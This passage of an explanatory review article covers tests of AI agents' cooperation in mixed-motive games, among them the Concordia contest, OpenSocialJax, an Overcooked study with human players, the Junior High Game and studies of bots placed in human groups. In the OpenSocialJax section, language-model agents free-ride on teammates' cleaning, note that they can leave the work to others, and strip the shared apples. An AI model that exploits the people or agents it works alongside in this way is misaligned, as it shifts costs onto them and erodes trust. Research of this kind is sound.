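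The organisers rescaled the scores so that 0 was the lowest possible result in a scenario and 1 the highest, and ranked the agents with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The average score was 0.426. The agents averaged almost 0.9 in one scenario but did poorly in most. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple "rational agent" baseline. The expected score was 10 to 20 percentage points lower when a scenario required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

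The rankings also depended on who else was playing. The agent that came first in the main evaluation came last when the six finalists played each other, below the baseline agent. Several teams reported that their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios than in the final, and *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* acknowledges that the agents may have been fitted too closely to the practice scenarios. No people played in the contest, so nobody knows how 0.426 compares with what a person would have scored.

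### Unfamiliar rules and current models

Gemma 2 is far behind current models. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, October 2026) tested eight newer ones, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in two worlds adapted from Melting Pot. The agents played in teams of five and could not talk. Each team played the same game five times in a row, and its members could keep notes from one trial to the next.

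The researchers hid some of the rules and drew them at random from tens of millions of possible sets, so an agent couldn't simply repeat information about a famous game from its training text. In the river-cleaning game, agents had to discover which pairs of tools removed which kinds of waste. In the other game, they had to learn which apples were worth most and which regrew fastest.

The agents discovered many of the rules, but this did not reliably lead them to cooperate. To measure how evenly a team shared the cleaning, Guo and colleagues squared each agent's share of the work, added the squares and divided 1 by the total. The result is 5 if all five agents do equal shares, and 2.5 if one does 60% and the others 10% each. It fell over the five trials for nearly every model. After a successful trial, some agents wrote in their notes that they could leave the cleaning to others.

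Every team in the apple game ate all the apples before the trial ended, after which none could regrow. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 agents made the apples last longest by waiting for them to regrow. But from the third trial on, almost all of these agents concluded that waiting was not worthwhile because their teammates, which were copies of the same model, would take the apples.

Guo and colleagues then formed mixed teams with one agent from each of five models. In the cleaning game, where one agent can clean the river for the whole team, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning while two of the others almost stopped. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's, but Claude earned far less than it had in a team of its own copies, and the agents that cleaned least gained most. In the apple game, where the others can eat whatever one agent leaves, Claude gave up its restraint,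 and the apples ran out as quickly as they did in teams of the other models.

The evidence comes from only three sets of rules per game. The ban on talking also matters, because people cooperated much more with both S# and GPT-5.2 when they could exchange messages.

None of these tests included people. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested a program with people in the cooking game Overcooked. They trained it with many different partners in many different kitchens, and had it practise predicting what would happen next, which requires guessing the partner's moves. 73 participants played with this program and five others in two kitchens not used in its training. The participants scored highest with the new program and rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating than the others.

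In Overcooked, however, both players receive the same reward for each dish. They may get in each other's way, but neither can gain by betraying the other.

| Test | What is new to the agent | Do interests conflict? | Do people play? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melting Pot | Partners | In most scenarios | No |
| Concordia contest | Partners and details of the story | Yes | No |
| OpenSocialJax | Map, hidden rules and, in mixed teams, partners | Yes | No |
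| Zhang and colleagues' cooking study | Partners and kitchens | No | Yes |

### The Junior High Game

Crandall has also studied a game that combines people, groups and conflict. Skaggs and Crandall (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in a Strategic Network Game with Complex Group Dynamics*, had people and programs play the Junior High Game, in which the aim is to become popular. In every round, each player divides a fixed number of tokens among three uses:

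- Giving a token to another player raises that player's popularity.
- Keeping a token preserves the player's own popularity and defends against attacks.
- Attacking with a token lowers the target's popularity and raises the attacker's, unless the target's defence blocks it.

Tokens from popular players have more effect. The strength of an attack or a defence is the number of tokens multiplied by the player's popularity, so a player with a popularity of 100 who attacks with 4 tokens can overcome one with a popularity of 50 who keeps 6 (400 against 300). Two players who give each other tokens both gain popularity. Attacking is the fastest way to gain popularity if nobody defends or retaliates, but it can start a long fight. Unlike the shared pot, this game lets players punish one person at a time.

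Skaggs and Crandall wanted a program that plays like people, not necessarily well or cooperatively. Their "community-aware" program sorts the players into groups based on past gifts and attacks, then chooses a group to join or support. It divides its tokens to strengthen that group, secure its own place in it and deal with outsiders. Thirty adjustable numbers control these decisions. For comparison, the researchers built a version of tit-for-tat for this game.

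The researchers fitted both programs to records of people playing, using two methods. With the first, they looked for the single set of parameter values that best matched people overall. With the second, they produced 100 sets to cover the range of strategies people use. They then compared games played entirely by programs with 15 games played by people, on 11 measures such as inequality, reciprocity and how far the players split into camps. The table includes random play for scale.

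| Program | Distance from human groups (lower is closer) |
|---|---|
| Community-aware, range of strategies | 3.4 |
| Tit-for-tat, range of strategies | 7.7 |
| Community-aware, single strategy | 9.2 |
| Tit-for-tat, single strategy | 11.6 |
| Random play | 18.8 |

Groups of the best-fitting program showed no statistically significant difference from human groups, though with only 15 human games, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference. However, the programs clearly changed their behaviour less from round to round than people did.

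The single-strategy programs gave away most of their tokens and rarely kept any or attacked. Their groups ended up richer and more equal than human groups. A program that imitates the average person can therefore produce a group very different from a human one, because the few members who attack have a large effect on the group.

Skaggs and Crandall tested whether people could spot the best-fitting program. They recruited eight experienced players for eight games, each with four people and four programs. Players knew these numbers, and after each game they said which of the other seven were programs. They were right 56.7% of the time. Someone who labelled four players as programs and three as people at random would average 51%, so the players may have noticed something, although a gap of this size could also be luck. The researchers instead compare the result with a chance level of 57.1%,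 which is the score of someone who calls everybody a program.

The programs attacked noticeably less than the people did, using 5% of their tokens to attack compared with the people's 15%. But they could follow the politics of a group. In one game, after two people attacked each other, three of the four programs and both of the other people sided with the better-connected of the two in the next round.

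### Bots in groups of people

Programs can help people without behaving like them. Shirado and Christakis (2017) placed bots in networks of people who had to coordinate their choices, and programmed the bots to make a small share of their moves at random. As Tsvetkova and colleagues describe it, groups with slightly random bots in central positions coordinated faster, especially on hard problems. The bots also reduced conflicts between people who were not directly connected to a bot, even when participants knew that some players were bots.

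A small example shows why random moves can help. Four players stand in a line, and each must pick red or green so that no neighbours match. Suppose they have picked red, green, green, red. The two in the middle match, but if either switches, that player will match the neighbour on the other side instead, so neither has a reason to switch. The two at the ends have no conflict, so they don't switch either. If the second player is a bot that switches to red at random, the first player now has a conflict and switches to green, and no neighbours match.

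In social dilemmas, the results for bots in human groups are mixed. The studies that Tsvetkova and colleagues review include several in which bots that always cooperated made little or no difference:

- Groups in which people could identify the bots did no better than groups of people alone.
- When people knew that there were bots but not which players they were, cooperation rose slightly among the bots' direct neighbours but not significantly across the network.
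- In another experiment, well-spread hidden bots did not raise cooperation, whether they always cooperated or returned what others did.

Elsewhere, a few hidden bots did increase cooperation, provided they were spread out and not all dealing with the same people. According to the review, people wait for someone else to cooperate first, so a few generous neighbours can get cooperation started. But people are more likely to take advantage once many others are cooperating.

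A single bot, known to everyone as a bot, succeeded where the hidden bots had failed. It suggested that people form links with cooperators and drop defectors, but did not play the game itself. This solves the problem with the shared pot, because losing a link hurts the defector without hurting the other members. It may also avoid the machine penalty, since people who follow the advice are cooperating with other people, not with the bot.

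### Simulated people

Many claims about mixed populations come from simulations in which the "people" are also programs. Si, He and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks*, simulated players in a Prisoner's Dilemma alongside bots that mostly cooperate and never change. Each simulated person compares payoffs with another player and copies that player's strategy with probability

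1 / (1 + exp(−K × d)).

Here d is how much more the other player earned, and K is the strength of imitation. If the other player earned 0.1 more, the chance of copying them is about 50% when K is 0.1, 73% when K is 10, and almost 100% when K is 100. As K rises, people go from copying almost at random to copying whoever earns more.

When everyone could meet everyone, the bots increased cooperation under weak imitation and made no difference once K was above about 100. On a grid where players met only their eight neighbours, the bots could reduce cooperation under strong imitation. Without bots, cooperators on a grid can survive in clusters if the temptation to defect is small. Bots probably disrupt this by giving nearby defectors easy payoffs, which makes defection look worth copying. This harm depended on a technical choice in the model, because the bots helped even on the grid when each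 player had a certain probability of cooperating and earned the payoff of whichever move came up.

He, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased third-party bots lead to a tradeoff between cooperation and social payoffs*, simulated bots that don't play but add or subtract points for everyone around them. On a grid, bots that took points from cooperators and defectors alike still increased cooperation, because cooperators cluster together and most of the penalties fell on defectors. These bots worked only under strong imitation, whereas Si and colleagues' bots worked best under weak imitation. As the number of third-party bots grew, the players' average payoff fell even while cooperation stayed high, partly because the bots took up places where people could have traded with each other.

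Neither simulation can show which result to expect from real people, because nobody measured how strongly people imitate each other in these games. People also do things the models leave out, such as waiting for someone else to go first. The simulations are more useful for choosing experiments, such as a test of whether the same bots help in an open group but do harm in a fixed network.

### What a good test would need

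A good test would use partners and rules that the program's designers have not seen. The hand-written winner of the Melting Pot contest and the drop in scores between Concordia's practice and final rounds both show how designers can tailor a program to details they know in advance. For language models, the game should also be too new to appear in their training text.

A test would need real stakes, because people who play for points alone may see no reason to betray a pleasant partner. Their earnings should depend on their results, as they did in the first study of S++ with people. A program has nothing to lose, but it can play for someone who does, as the agents did when they traded belongings on behalf of Anthropic's employees.

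The game must also last long enough for betrayal to become tempting, and players should not know when it will end. A single trial of OpenSocialJax would not have shown most of the free-riding, which grew as agents learned that others would do the work. In the Junior High Game, players become more dangerous as they become more popular, so an ally who is harmless in round 2 may be a threat by round 20.

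Finally, the test would need a human control group. An experimenter could have groups of five play for money, with the program replacing one person in half of the groups. Comparing how much the other four members earn would show whether the program is a better member than a person, without rewarding it for exploiting them. The experimenter should tell only some groups which member is the program, to separate the effect of its play from the machine penalty. The experiment would also need many groups, because members of a group influence each other and their results are not independent. A hundred groups would take 450 people, more than twice as many as took part in all three of the original studies of S++ and S#.
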